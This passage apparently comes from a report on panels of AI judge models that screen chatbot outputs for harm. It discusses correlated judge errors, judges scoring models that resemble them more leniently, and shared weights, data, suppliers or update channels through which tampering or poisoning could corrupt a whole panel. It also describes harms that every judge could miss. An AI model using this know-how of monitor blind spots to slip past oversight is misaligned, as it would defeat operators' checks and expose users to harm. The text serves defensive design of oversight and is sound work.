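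Judges also tend to favour models that resemble them. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, had nine judges mark the answers of 39 models without an answer key. Judges gave higher scores to models whose mistakes were more like their own, with an average correlation of 0.84 between score and similarity. This was partly because the similar models were also more accurate, but a correlation of 0.35 to 0.65 remained after the researchers controlled for accuracy. For example, a large Qwen model marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers correct and only 67% of a large Llama model's, although the Llama model had scored ten points higher on a multiple-choice version of the test. An operator who uses other Qwen models to judge an altered Qwen model may therefore have a lenient panel even if nobody has altered the judges.

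None of these studies involved judges that an adversary had altered, and most didn't cover harm. They measure how often unaltered models fail together, which is weak evidence of how often tampering would affect several judges at once.

### What counts as a separate judge?

Two judges are separate units only if no single event can corrupt both, so the operator has to ask what they share.

| What the judges share | Event that could affect all of them |
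|---|---|
| Base weights | An adversary tampers with the original checkpoint |
| Training data | Someone plants harmful examples in a common dataset |
| Supplier | An insider alters several of the company's models |
| Update channel | A malicious update replaces every judge's weights |

The judges on a good panel would differ in all four respects. Three judges from three suppliers still count as one if they all automatically install updates from the same compromised server. The judges should also not share base weights with the model they evaluate, because tampering with those weights could corrupt both. The software that counts the votes is a common point of failure in every panel, and adding judges does not protect it.

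Different brand names don't establish that judges are independent. Kim and colleagues found that a model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong. They knew of no publicly stated connection between the two models. An operator can use a few thousand labelled questions to run the same check on a proposed panel of judges. Near-total agreement on wrong answers suggests a common origin, though low agreement doesn't rule out a shared supplier or update channel.

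Choosing models from different families helps less with honest mistakes than one might expect. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, studied pairs of 15 open models from five families that judged whether statements were true. If the two members of a pair wrongly accept false statements at rates p₁ and p₂, and ρ is the correlation between these errors, they both accept a false statement at the rate

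p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)).

With one type of probe reading the models' activations, pairing models from different families reduced ρ from 0.36 to 0.26. But both models in a pair still accepted 8.9% of false statements, compared with 9.8% for pairs from the same family. With another type of probe, the rate was slightly higher for pairs from different families. The first term of the formula depends only on accuracy, so for errors not caused by tampering, a more accurate judge may help more than one from a different family. A judge from a different supplier still helps protect against tampering, even if it makes many of the same mistakes.

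### What partly correlated judges are good for

Correlated judges can still catch some of each other's accidental errors. Suppose two judges each miss 10% of harmful outputs, and their errors have a correlation of 0.39, as in Kohli's panel. By the formula above, if the operator blocks every output that either judge flags, adding the second judge cuts the misses from 10% to 4.5%. If the judges were independent, it would cut them to 1%.

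The measurements give some support to this. In Gorbett and colleagues' main comparison, the second probe disagreed with about 40% of the better probe's wrong acceptances. The models' own yes-or-no answers did much worse, typically between 1% and 16% on three of the datasets, largely because the models answered "yes" too readily. Chen found that among models of similar quality, a mix with weakly correlated errors did better than one with strongly correlated errors.

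How the operator combines the votes also matters. The 15 models that collectively knew Colombian law but did worse than their best member were combined by majority vote, which discards a correct answer that only a few judges give. If the operator instead blocks an output whenever the judges disagree, those few judges can stop it. Knight and Leveson describe a railway system around Gothenburg in which two separately written programs controlled the signals, and the lights turned red if their results differed. A chatbot operator can likewise hold back a disputed output for a person to read.

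Agreement is harder to check. Gorbett and colleagues show how to find some shared errors without knowing the right answers, by asking each model about a statement and its opposite. If two models accept both "61 is larger than 72" and "61 is smaller than 72", they must share an error. An operator could ask each judge whether a text is harmful and, separately, whether it is harmless. But judges that are consistently wrong would pass this check. Gorbett and colleagues prove that without labels or further assumptions, no analysis of the verdicts can distinguish such shared errors from agreement on the truth.

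An adversary can also aim for the kinds of harm that every judge on the panel misses, without corrupting any of them. To find out how much the whole panel misses, the operator needs people to read a random sample of the outputs that every judge approved.
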